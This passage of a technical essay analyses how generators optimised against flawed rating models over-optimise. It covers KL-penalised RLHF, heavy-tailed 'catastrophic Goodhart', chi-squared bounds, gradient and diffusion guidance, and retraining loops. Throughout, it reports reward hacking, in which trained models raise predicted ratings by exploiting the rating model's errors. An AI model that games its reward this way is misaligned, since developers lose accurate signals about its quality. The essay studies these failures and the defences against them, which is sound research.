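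If fine-tuning only maximized the predicted rating, the ideal fine-tuned copy of the generator would return the single top-rated output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be a poor result even with a perfect rating model, because a language model should be able to write more than one text. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original generator.

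### The objective and its optimum

Let γ be the original generator's distribution, as before, and π the copy's. Training tries to maximise

E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖γ),

where KL(π‖γ) is the average of log(π(x)/γ(x)) over the copy's outputs. The constant β sets the price of drifting, in rating points. With β = 0.1, an output that has become twice as likely as under γ costs 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07 points, each time it appears. For a text, the logarithm of the density ratio is a sum over its tokens (words or parts of words). Training code can therefore charge the penalty token by token and add the rating at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

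We can write down the best possible π exactly. Let Z be the average of exp(r̂(x)/β) over γ, and define

π*(x) = γ(x)·exp(r̂(x)/β)/Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂(x) = β log(π*(x)/γ(x)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the γ terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

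### The rating as evidence

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues interpret the generator as the prior and exp(r̂/β) as the strength of the evidence. Suppose r̂ is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r̂) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the generator's texts given that they are inoffensive.

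Other values of β change how heavily the rating counts as evidence. Since exp(r̂/β) is exp(r̂) raised to the power 1/β, setting β = 0.1 amounts to counting the same rating ten times, as if ten independent judges had agreed on it, which also multiplies any error in the rating by ten.

The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. We can approximate π* by fine-tuning, or we can draw samples from γ and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), which needs no training. Both methods are affected by the rating model's errors, because those errors are part of π*. Korbak and colleagues take the rating model as given and concede that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β.

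Gillen noticed that the optimum π* becomes a quantilizer if the evidence term exp(r̂/β) is replaced with an indicator that is 1 when the predicted rating is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Then π* is γ restricted to the outputs above t. In the training objective, the logarithm of the indicator replaces the rating, so an output below the threshold scores minus infinity. Gillen suggests a smooth approximation to avoid this.

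A finite penalty works nearly as well. Suppose outputs in the top 1% score 0 and all others score −10, with β = 1. At the optimum, only about 0.45% of outputs come from below the threshold, and no output is more than 100 times as likely as under γ. In practice, though, 99% of the early samples would get the same score, so they would provide little training signal.

### What the optimum does with artefacts

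With ordinary ratings there is no such cap, because the density ratio exp(r̂/β)/Z grows exponentially with the predicted rating. In the invented example with β = 1, the ordinary photographs contribute e^0.5, or about 1.6, to Z, and the artefacts contribute 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or about 485. So the artefacts, which were one in a million under γ, take 99.7% of the probability at the optimum. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns an artefact only once in ten thousand tries.

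| β | Chance of an artefact | Average predicted rating | Average true rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07% | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 2.3 | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 19.9 | −10.0 |

No value of β gives an average true rating above about 0.38, a tenth of what the best quantilizer achieves. Any β low enough to improve the ordinary photographs much also makes the generator produce mostly artefacts.

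This is because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the density ratio. Returning only artefacts makes them a million times likelier, but the penalty is only β × log(1,000,000), or 13.8β. With β = 1, that is 13.8 points, which is less than the gain of 20. In general, an output with probability p under γ can dominate the fine-tuned generator's outputs when its advantage in predicted rating exceeds roughly β·log(1/p).

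Limiting the total KL divergence instead of penalizing it can also allow frequent artefacts. A distribution with the same KL divergence from γ as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could return an artefact 38% of the time and keep the ordinary photographs in their original proportions relative to one another.

Capping the ratings helps much more. If engineers cap all predicted ratings at 4, the optimum for β = 1 includes an artefact in only about one in 30,000 outputs. Lowering β to 0.25 would then give an average predicted rating of 3.3, with an artefact in 0.5% of outputs.

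### Why training may not get there

Fine-tuning approximates π* from samples, without listing every possible output. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training samples responses from the model, scores them and changes the model a little at a time, and developers often limit the size of each change. An output's own score can affect training only if that output is sampled. In the invented example, even 100,000 samples from the original generator would probably include no artefact.

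That isn't a dependable safeguard. A neural network can't raise the probability of one picture without affecting similar ones, so if artefacts share features with highly rated photographs, they become more probable even before the model has produced one. Once it does produce one, the rating of 20 makes training raise that artefact's probability sharply. Longer training gives this more chances to happen.

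Training can also miss the optimum because the code doesn't follow the stated objective. The exact KL divergence involves a sum over all possible texts, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate can be right on average and still change the model in the wrong way.

Two estimates of the penalty are common. One is the log ratio log(π/γ) for each token, and the other adds a term that makes it vary less. Training code can either subtract the estimate from the rating or add it directly to the loss, the quantity that training reduces by following its gradient. When the model trains on its own fresh samples, only subtracting the simple log ratio from the rating gives the correct gradient on average. If the log ratio is in the loss instead, its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise without penalizing drift. In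 experiments, runs that put the log ratio in the loss were often unstable.

The popular training algorithm GRPO puts the other estimate in the loss. This also gives the wrong gradient, although training remained stable. Shah and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with β = 0.05. The correct version did about 6% better than GRPO's in relative terms on mathematics, and 19% better on physics, chemistry and biology questions. The training rewards came from checking answers, so these gains don't measure protection against a flawed rating model.

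Stopping training early is a simpler way to limit drift. Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty raised the predicted rating at a given KL divergence but not the true rating. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that such penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training when the divergence reaches a set level.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The invented artefacts all have the same score, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider errors that can be arbitrarily large, with larger ones being rarer. They write the predicted rating as the true rating plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

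Their main theorem says that, if predicted ratings are heavy-tailed under γ, some distribution has an average predicted rating as high as we like and a KL divergence from γ as close to zero as we like. The proof constructs one:

1. Shift the ratings so that their average under γ is zero. Pick a large threshold t, and raise the total probability of outputs rated above t to c/t, where c is the improvement wanted.
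2. Each of these outputs has a rating above t, so together they raise the average by about c or more.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P), where P is the original probability of a rating above t. Because the tail is heavy, log(1/P) is eventually smaller than at for any positive a. The divergence is then below ac, which we can make as small as we like.

For example, suppose the chance of a rating above t is 1/t³. Giving outputs rated above 1,000,000 a total probability of one in 100,000 raises the average rating by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If the true ratings have light tails, their average hardly changes, because 99,999 outputs in 100,000 still come from the old distribution.

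In the earlier formula, Z is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, in which the predicted rating rises without limit while the true rating is no better than the original generator's. They add that only some high-scoring distributions fail this way, so training could find others that do improve the true rating.

The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true rating. Since exp((r + e)/β) = exp(r/β)·exp(e/β), independent errors don't affect how π* distributes the true ratings. The result is the same as optimising r directly, and lowering β keeps improving the true rating. Kwa and colleagues state this for light-tailed errors in general, but it requires Z to be finite for every β. Normally distributed errors meet that condition, but errors with an exponential tail make Z infinite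 once β is small enough.

Whether the errors are independent of true quality matters as much as the tails of their distribution. In one of their examples, true ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one point of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest predicted ratings belong to mediocre outputs, so strong selection can't push the average true rating past 1. A quantilizer with a very small q has the same problem.

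### What real rating models look like

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the ratings that two public models give to text. One model has 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, has 7 billion. Starling's ratings of 16,000 short texts sampled from the language model Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. The smaller model's ratings of 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also roughly normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's ratings of random tokens followed the same pattern.

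Samples of this size reveal little about rare outputs, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling rates highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and its probability under Llama was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence but raise the average rating by only about 0.02.

The penalty therefore protects strongly against this kind of gibberish, but only weakly against overrated outputs that the generator already produces now and then, such as a confident answer with an invented fact. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse cases. Kwa and colleagues also think errors in practice depend on quality, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation despite the light tails measured here.

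Even the protection against improbable outputs depends on the generator's probabilities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a generator that imitates a trusted person. If the imitator can't rule out that the person would take an action, it gives that action a small probability, which optimisation can exploit. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that assigns lower probabilities and requests human help when it is uncertain. Limiting divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the person. This approach requires continued human supervision, and there may be no usable behaviour that stays close enough to the imitator.

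### Penalising large density ratios more strictly

The chi-squared divergence charges for the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = E_π[π(x)/γ(x)] − 1.

In the heavy-tailed example, where the KL divergence was 0.0003, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. It falls between KL and the quantilizer's cap in the Rényi family mentioned earlier, because the Rényi divergence at α = 2 is log(1 + χ²).

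Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on it. Measure both ratings in standard deviations from their averages under γ, and let ρ be the correlation between them there. Then

E_π[r] ≥ (E_π[r̂] − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ.

The proof splits r̂ into ρ·r and a remainder with variance 1 − ρ² under γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from γ to π can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). Subtracting this maximum from the predicted rating and dividing by ρ gives the bound.

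In the invented example, ρ is 0.9996, so the rating model would look excellent in a test. For a system that returns only artefacts, √χ² is about 1,000 and the deduction is 30 points. A predicted rating of 20 then becomes a guaranteed rating of at least −10, and −10 is exactly what people would give. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the deduction is only 0.3 points.

A penalty proportional to χ² also turns the optimum into the ramp that InferenceTimePessimism uses. At a similar average predicted rating, the ramp still returns the invented artefacts more often than a quantilizer does.

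Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model. A large rating model provided the true rating, and a smaller one provided the predicted rating. The table gives each method's median over five runs at its best penalty strength.

| Training | True rating |
|---|---|
| Original model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. The KL and chi-squared results differed by 0.13, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, though the chi-squared runs varied less. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true rating, which an engineer usually can't measure so freely. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) likewise argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. They add a chi-squared penalty by changing one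 line of Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains on preferences without a separate rating model.

### Whether developers still use the KL penalty

The KL penalty remains the standard method for learned rating models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) presents it as typical of RLHF, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes it as common practice for keeping text fluent and limiting reward exploitation.

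Developers differ on whether to use the penalty when training models to reason through long problems. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open training system, drops it because such models have to move far from where they started. It also replaces the rating model with a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct, which removes the main source of the errors that the penalty guards against. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in dropping the penalty. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team behind the Kimi models kept a penalty.

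NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to models that haven't already been fine-tuned. Its researchers started from a model that could already reason and kept a very small penalty (β = 0.0001) to stabilise training and keep outputs varied. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. After each replacement, the penalty measures drift only from the new reference, so it no longer limits the total distance from the original generator.

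The effect of removing the penalty depends on the setting. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on fresh samples, a lower β gave better scores in mathematics. When the training samples came from versions of the model several updates old, as they often do in large runs, training without a penalty became unstable, and a correctly placed penalty helped stabilise it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps declining without a penalty. The penalty preserves variety if the original model is already capable, but can limit how much a weak one improves.

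Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee stability either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied rewards based on a model's own certainty. On a small model, a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse of training but didn't prevent it. *ARMOR* (2026) tried β as high as 1 and found no setting at which training was stable and the model kept improving. The model stayed close to the original on the answers it gave, but it had stopped using some of the original's ways of reasoning. KL(π‖γ) penalises this loss only weakly because it averages over the new model's outputs, where those ways of reasoning no longer appear.

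These are mostly published methods for open models, and the largest companies may do something different. The experiments that succeeded without the penalty also relied on checked answers. When Laidlaw and colleagues used a learned rating model instead, their run without a penalty ended far below the model it started from.

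## Steering the generator with the rating model's gradient

Drawing samples and keeping the best becomes impractical when high-rated outputs are very rare. In the invented example, about one ordinary photograph in a billion scores above 6. A generator making 100 pictures a second would take about four months to produce one of these, and would also produce about a thousand artefacts in that time.

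An engineer who can compute the gradient of the predicted rating r̂ can use it to adjust the generator's input, or the steps by which it forms a picture, to increase r̂. A few hundred adjustments can reach ratings that random sampling would almost never reach.

### Searching the latent space

A GAN turns a latent vector z into a picture G(z), which the rating model scores. Both are neural networks, so a program can work backwards through them and compute how each number in z affects the score. The search looks for the z that maximises

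r̂(G(z)) + λ·log p(z),

where p(z) is the density of the latent vector and λ sets its weight. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random z.
2. Compute the picture and its predicted rating.
3. Find the small change in z that raises the objective fastest, and make it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically a few hundred times.

Both networks stay fixed. If the latent numbers are independent and normally distributed, log p(z) is −|z|²/2 plus a constant, so the second term pulls z towards zero. Mishra and colleagues would rather use the density of the output among real data, but nobody can compute it, so they assume it is roughly proportional to p(z) for a well-trained generator. This assumption is doubtful because generators stretch latent space unevenly.

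The approach grew out of activation maximisation. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied it to CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet, the classifier used to make the 2014 fooling images. They changed the input of a generator rather than the pixels themselves. The generator rebuilds ImageNet photographs from CaffeNet's internal features. The search now produced recognisable objects, which they describe as almost real.

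Limiting each number in the generator's input to a range typical of real photographs improved the images substantially. The researchers also subtracted a small penalty for the length of the input from the objective. They chose the settings by looking at the pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was. Image quality fell when the network under study had a different architecture from CaffeNet's. Their generator had no natural procedure for drawing random samples, so it didn't define a base distribution from which to measure drift.

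*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) extended the method by adding a prior on the generator's input and letting users combine different priors and targets, according to *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023). The prior was a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise and can therefore move unusual inputs back towards familiar ones.

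Mishra and colleagues used an ordinary GAN with 128 latent numbers. They tried 27 combinations of λ, step size and number of steps, and favoured the one whose scores had a mean and spread closest to those of the 50 top-scoring real music excerpts, rather than the one with the highest scores. This combination changed the starting sounds only slightly, while the worst one reached unrealistically high scores of up to 78. An engineer could use the same check on photographs, since a predicted rating far above that of any real photograph is suspicious. The check would miss an artefact with a more ordinary score.

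### Why realistic form doesn't limit the pressure

Suppose, for example, that z consists of 512 independent standard normal variables and r̂(G(z)) = a·z, where a is a fixed vector of length 1. The predicted ratings of ordinary samples then also follow a standard normal distribution. The objective is highest at z = a/λ, where the predicted rating is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the search reaches a predicted rating of 10, which ordinary samples exceed about once in 10²³ draws.

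If the search runs long enough, every starting point leads to the same vector. The density ratio then has no upper bound, so the guarantees for quantilizers and best-of-n no longer apply.

Keeping z at the typical length of about 22.6 doesn't restore them, because the vector 22.6a also has that length and a predicted rating of 22.6. A random sample has about a 10⁻¹¹³ chance of scoring that high. The generator still limits what kind of picture comes out, but not how strongly the search selects for the rating model's errors.

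There is also no general limit on how often the search returns an artefact. Suppose artefacts come from one millionth of the latent space, but the rating rises steadily towards them from 1% of starting points. The search will then return an artefact 1% of the time, 10,000 times as often as the generator alone. The multiplier depends on how r̂ varies across the latent space, which an engineer can't know in advance.

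### Latent points that decode to nothing valid

A search can also reach latent vectors for which the generator itself fails. Such failures are easy to detect in chemistry, because software can check whether an output describes a molecule.

*Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016) represents molecules as SMILES strings, a text format. For example, benzene is c1ccccc1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. If either 1 is missing, the string is invalid. The researchers first trained a plain autoencoder, which is like a VAE without the randomness and only learns to decode vectors that come from real molecules. They warn that the rest of the latent space may contain large "dead areas" that decode to invalid strings.

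The researchers therefore switched to a VAE. During training, a VAE adds random noise to each latent vector before decoding it, so the points around each training molecule also have to decode properly. A penalty discourages gaps between these neighbourhoods. According to the review *Generative Models for Automatic Chemical Design* (2019), they searched the space with a Gaussian process, which predicts a property at each point and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

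The noise makes invalid outputs less likely but can't cover the whole latent space, since each molecule's vector had 156 or 196 numbers, depending on the dataset. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (2017) adds a learned constraint that keeps the search in a feasible region of that space. Another solution is to change the generator. *All SMILES Variational Autoencoder* (2019) points out that models that work directly on the graph of atoms and bonds can avoid invalid strings entirely.

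These repairs guarantee that the output has a valid form, but its rating can still be inaccurate. For example, a valid molecule's predicted property can be far from its real value.

### Guidance in diffusion models

A diffusion model can be steered at every step. Let γₜ be the distribution of training pictures after adding step t's amount of noise. At step t, the network estimates the gradient of log γₜ(xₜ), which is the direction in which the noisy picture xₜ becomes more probable.

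Now suppose we want only pictures that people would call good. By Bayes' rule, the density of noisy pictures that turn out good is proportional to γₜ(xₜ)·p(good | xₜ). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

∇ log γₜ(xₜ | good) = ∇ log γₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log p(good | xₜ).

In classifier guidance, the generator supplies the first term on the right and a separate classifier supplies the second. Engineers usually multiply the second term by a guidance scale α, which raises the classifier's probability to the power α. If two pictures have classifier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the classifier term gives the first 1.5 times as much weight as the second when α = 1, and about 58 times as much when α = 10.

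A rating model can replace the classifier, with r̂ in place of the log probability. Perfect guidance would then sample from the distribution proportional to γ(x)·exp(α·r̂(x)), which is also the optimum of fine-tuning with a KL penalty when β = 1/α. So it would have the weakness described in the previous section. In the invented example, 99.7% of the outputs would be artefacts at α = 1.

In practice, guidance only approximates the correct gradient, which depends on the average of exp(α·r̂) over all the finished pictures that the noisy one might become. Systems usually replace this average with the score of a single picture, either the current noisy one or an estimate of the finished one. The rating model then scores noisy or blurred pictures unlike those it was trained on, and following its gradient can add the kind of fine pattern that fools a classifier.

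Classifier-free guidance needs no separate classifier. Engineers train the generator with a label c for each picture, such as a description or a quality level, and leave out the label at random in a small share of cases. The network then learns to predict the noise both with the label and without it. During sampling, the system combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ) + g·(ε(xₜ | c) − ε(xₜ)).

Here ε is the predicted noise and g is the guidance scale. Setting g = 1 gives ordinary sampling with the label, and a larger g strengthens the label's effect. The difference in brackets corresponds to the gradient of log p(c | xₜ), so in effect the generator acts as its own classifier. A large g still moves the output away from the training distribution.

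### What high guidance does to pictures

In *IQA-Adapter*, Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of steering with models that predict how people would judge an image's quality. For the first kind, they added the gradient of the log quality score to each of the 35 sampling steps of SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model. They used α = 30, with an extra weight that rose from 0 to 1 over the steps.

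The pictures' scores rose on the quality model that supplied the gradient but fell on most others. At high scales the pictures contained patterns specific to the model in use. The patterns formed grids with TRES and HYPER-IQA and were concentrated in smaller regions with TOPIQ and DBCNN. Scores on a few quality models rose even when the gradient came from an unrelated one, which the researchers take as a sign that these few models are easy to fool.

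Abud and colleagues' alternative is an adapter, a small network attached to SDXL that takes a target quality score as input. They trained it on about three million images labelled with predicted quality scores, then set the target to the 99th percentile of the training set. Sampling doesn't use the quality model's gradient. Scores rose by an average of 7% to 9%, and those from the quality model used in training rose little more than those from the other quality models. People preferred the adapter's picture to the original generator's for 60% of prompts, and the original for 32%.

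Asking for the 99th percentile is similar to quantilization, because real training images have reached that level of predicted quality. However, it sets no strict cap, since engineers can turn up the adapter's strength. Strengths between 0.5 and 0.75 worked best, while those above 0.9 produced artefacts that lowered both visual quality and the scores. The adapter also learns the quality models' weaknesses. These models often can't detect distorted limbs, because most of their training data is real photographs.

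### Fine-tuning image generators on predicted ratings

Engineers can also use the ratings to change the generator permanently. Some methods backpropagate the rating model's gradient through the sampling steps to update the generator's weights. Others use reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores. Both methods can lead to reward hacking, where the generator raises its predicted rating by exploiting the rating model's errors. Some researchers suspect that using the gradient directly makes this worse.

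Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator called Janus-Pro with several rating models, for about 3,000 steps each:

- **HPS**, which predicts human preference, led to vivid, over-saturated pictures. The measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.
- **GDino**, an object detector, and **ORM**, which judges whether a picture matches its description, led to simpler scenes with less variety.
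- **HPS and GDino together** gave steadier results, but the pictures still looked over-saturated and unrealistic.

All of these settings also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with an artefact. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. Another model, Aesthetic Score, did so in only 84. GDino and ORM gave both pictures the same score in more than two thirds of pairs.

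Hong and colleagues then built a rating model for artefacts by tuning the instructions for an existing vision-language model on about 200 labelled images. It scored the clean picture higher in 161 pairs. Training on HPS alone had raised the generator's realism score on a benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding the artefact model raised it to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. A flawed rating model such as HPS can therefore improve a weak generator's average picture while still introducing new defects.

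*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes other failures, including blank images, video clips without motion, and 3D objects with several front faces. The last can happen when a rating model scores only flat views of the object. According to the survey, one cause is that training algorithms such as GRPO rescale the scores within each group of outputs. Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 then have the same effect as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so training can amplify meaningless differences.

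Stopping early helps, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that it halts training before the collapse without removing its cause. *PAST* (August 2026) describes the problem as still unresolved, although it reports that adding rewards for the intermediate steps reduces it.

### Resampling unfinished pictures

Sequential Monte Carlo also uses ratings during generation, but only to choose among unfinished samples. The version in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025), Feynman-Kac steering, works like this:

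1. Start k pictures, or particles, from independent random noise.
2. Run the diffusion model on each one for several steps.
3. Estimate the predicted rating of each finished picture, and turn it into a weight, the potential.
4. Draw k particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Promising particles may be copied, and others disappear.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pictures are finished.

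For example, suppose four particles have estimated ratings r̂ of 1, 0, 0 and −1, and each weight is exp(r̂). The weights are then 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, so each draw has a 53% chance of picking the first particle and a 7% chance of picking the last. The system resamples only at intervals, because a picture hardly changes from one step to the next and resampling at every step would achieve little.

*SteerX* (2025), which applies the method to 3D scenes, explains that the potentials along each path have to multiply to exp(λ·r̂(x)). With enough particles, the outputs then follow γ(x)·exp(λ·r̂(x)). One choice of potential is exp(λ·d), where d is the change in estimated rating since the last resampling. The changes add up to the final rating if the first change is measured from zero. But if ratings have a maximum, a particle that reaches it early can't gain any more and gets low weights from then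 on.

Unlike a gradient search, resampling can increase the expected cost only by a limited factor. By the same argument as for best-of-n, a randomly chosen survivor of one resampling of k particles has an expected cost of at most k times the average before it. After R resamplings, the limit is kᴿ times. With four particles and five resamplings, the limit is 1,024, so at most about 0.1% of outputs in the invented example are artefacts. With 100 particles and five resamplings, the limit is ten billion, which offers no protection, and the outputs can approach the intended distribution, in which artefacts may dominate.

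Feynman-Kac steering works with rating procedures that have no gradient, which matters in biology. *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman-Kac steering* (2025) applies it to RFdiffusion, a generator of protein structures. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) extends it to flow-matching models, which turn noise into outputs by following a learned flow. The computation grows in proportion to the number of particles, and stronger selection leaves less variety among them.

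Estimating the final rating from an unfinished sample can take a lot of computation. In a small test problem, *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) uses 100,000 particles for each diffusion model and includes the ratings at 51 evenly spaced times. It estimates each rating by running a copy of the particle to the end. As intended, stronger steering gradually moved the samples towards the higher-rated outcomes, but a system that makes large photographs could do only a tiny fraction of this computation.

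### Searching with few evaluations

Sometimes each rating is expensive, for example because it requires a laboratory test or a long simulation. Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, reduce the search to a few dimensions. Their method, O³, starts from K seed vectors, which can be random latent vectors or ones that gave good outputs. It searches only combinations

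z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K,

where the weights are not negative and their squares add up to 1. The second condition keeps the length of z typical. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 satisfy it, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, whereas a plain average of two seeds would be about 29% too short. A further transformation turns the allowed weights into a simple box with K − 1 dimensions, which standard optimisation programs can search without gradients.

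The researchers allowed 100 evaluations for spaces built from 3 or 9 seeds and 1,000 for spaces built from 90. They used 10 image descriptions and compared O³ with best-of-n and two other ways of building the search space. They report substantially higher scores than ordinary sampling across image and protein tasks. In one illustration, three seed images scored 1.31, 1.61 and 1.64, and the best image in the space between them scored 1.96.

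The number of seeds also affects how strongly the search can select. In the earlier case where r̂(G(z)) = a·z, the best point in a space of nine random seeds has a rating of about 2.0 on average, below the 2.5 that best-of-100 achieves. With 90 seeds, the average is about 6.7, which ordinary samples reach about once in 100 billion draws. Real ratings depend on z in more complicated ways, so small spaces may contain better outputs than this calculation suggests. But it shows that the search can select strongly even with typical latent vectors and a modest budget.

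### Choosing the initial noise

A diffusion model's starting noise strongly affects its final picture. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, trained small networks to predict a picture's rating from the description and the noise alone. They generated 20 pictures for each of 5,000 descriptions with each of four diffusion models, giving 100,000 examples per model. To make a new picture, the system draws 100 noises, predicts a rating for each, and runs the diffusion model only on the noise with the highest predicted rating.

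This is best-of-100 with a different ranking, so the expected cost is still at most 100 times its value under γ. On one type of graphics processor, the two predictors that need less compute chose among 100 noises for SDXL in less than 0.1 seconds, and generating a picture took 6.4 seconds. Generating all 100 pictures before choosing would take more than ten minutes.

But the improvement is small. For the model DreamShaper, the best predictor raised the average score on PickScore, a model of human preference, from 22.604 to 22.624. In a test with SDXL, Kim and Mills trained the predictors on HPSv2's ratings and compared the chosen pictures with ordinary ones for 100 descriptions. The chosen picture scored higher on HPSv2 in 52 to 58 cases, depending on the predictor, but on ImageReward, another rating model, in only 39 to 43. It scored higher on all four rating models in the test in 12 to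 16 cases.

For DreamShaper, the scores from the two predictors that need less compute correlated with the actual ratings at 0.56 to 0.73. Some of that correlation may come from identifying descriptions that usually lead to high-rated pictures, which doesn't help to choose between noise samples for the same description.

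## Repeating the selection: retraining rounds and sequences of steps

Developers often select more than once. They may retrain the generator on its own top-rated outputs and then select from the new generator, or build an output such as a plan in many steps and select at each step. In both cases the limits that hold for a single selection multiply, so after a few repetitions they may give very little protection.

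### Retraining on the top-rated outputs

The retraining loop works like this:

1. Draw a large batch from the generator.
2. Keep the top fraction q by predicted rating.
3. Retrain the generator on the outputs kept.
4. Start again with the new generator.

Suppose each retrained generator exactly reproduces the distribution of the outputs kept. After one round, the generator samples from the top fraction q of γ. The second round keeps the top fraction q of those outputs, which is the top q² of γ, and after k rounds the generator samples from the top qᵏ. It is then a quantilizer with fraction qᵏ, so its expected cost is at most (1/q)ᵏ times the expected cost under γ.

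In the invented example with q = 0.1, each round makes the artefacts ten times as common. The average true rating is still high after four rounds but falls in the fifth. After six rounds, the generator produces only artefacts.

The loop also reduces the number of samples needed for strong selection. Keeping the top millionth in one step takes a million draws for each output kept. Six rounds at q = 0.1 take only 60 draws for each output in the final set, if every round keeps the same number, plus the compute for retraining.

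However, an engineer can look at the outputs between rounds. At first the artefacts are too rare to find without examining a huge number of samples. After three rounds the rate is one in 1,000, and 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An engineer who checks at that point can still stop the loop or correct the rating model.

Real retraining isn't exact. Unless the first batch is very large, it will probably contain no artefacts, so the first round may well eliminate them. But retraining also introduces errors. Suppose the second retraining causes the generator to make a new kind of artefact once in 10,000 samples. If the rating model overrates this artefact, four more rounds can fill the whole output with it. The limit of (1/q)ᵏ doesn't cover this case, because the original generator may never have produced that artefact.

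### Tying each round to the original generator

Researchers who design proteins and molecules have studied such loops closely. Their rating model predicts a physical property, such as how brightly a protein glows, and the true rating is what a measurement would show.

In David Brookes and Jennifer Listgarten's *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), each round weights the generator's samples by their predicted probability of meeting a target, then retrains the generator on the weighted samples. Nothing keeps later rounds close to the starting data. Brookes and Listgarten present this as an advantage, arguing that a fixed generator may restrict the search unnecessarily.

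A few months later Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, put the tie back, because predictions become unreliable far from the training data. Let S be the event that the property meets the target, for example that brightness exceeds some threshold. Their method aims at the original generator's distribution given S:

π*(x) = γ(x)·P(S | x)/P(S).

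Here P(S | x) is the rating model's probability that x meets the target, and P(S) is the average of that probability over outputs drawn from γ. Since P(S | x) is at most 1, π* makes no output more than 1/P(S) times as likely as γ does. If the rating model only ever gave probabilities of 0 or 1, π* would be a quantilizer with q = P(S).

When S is rare, almost no samples from γ meet the target, so the method approaches it in stages. In each round it does the following:

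1. Draw samples from the current generator πₜ, which starts out equal to γ.
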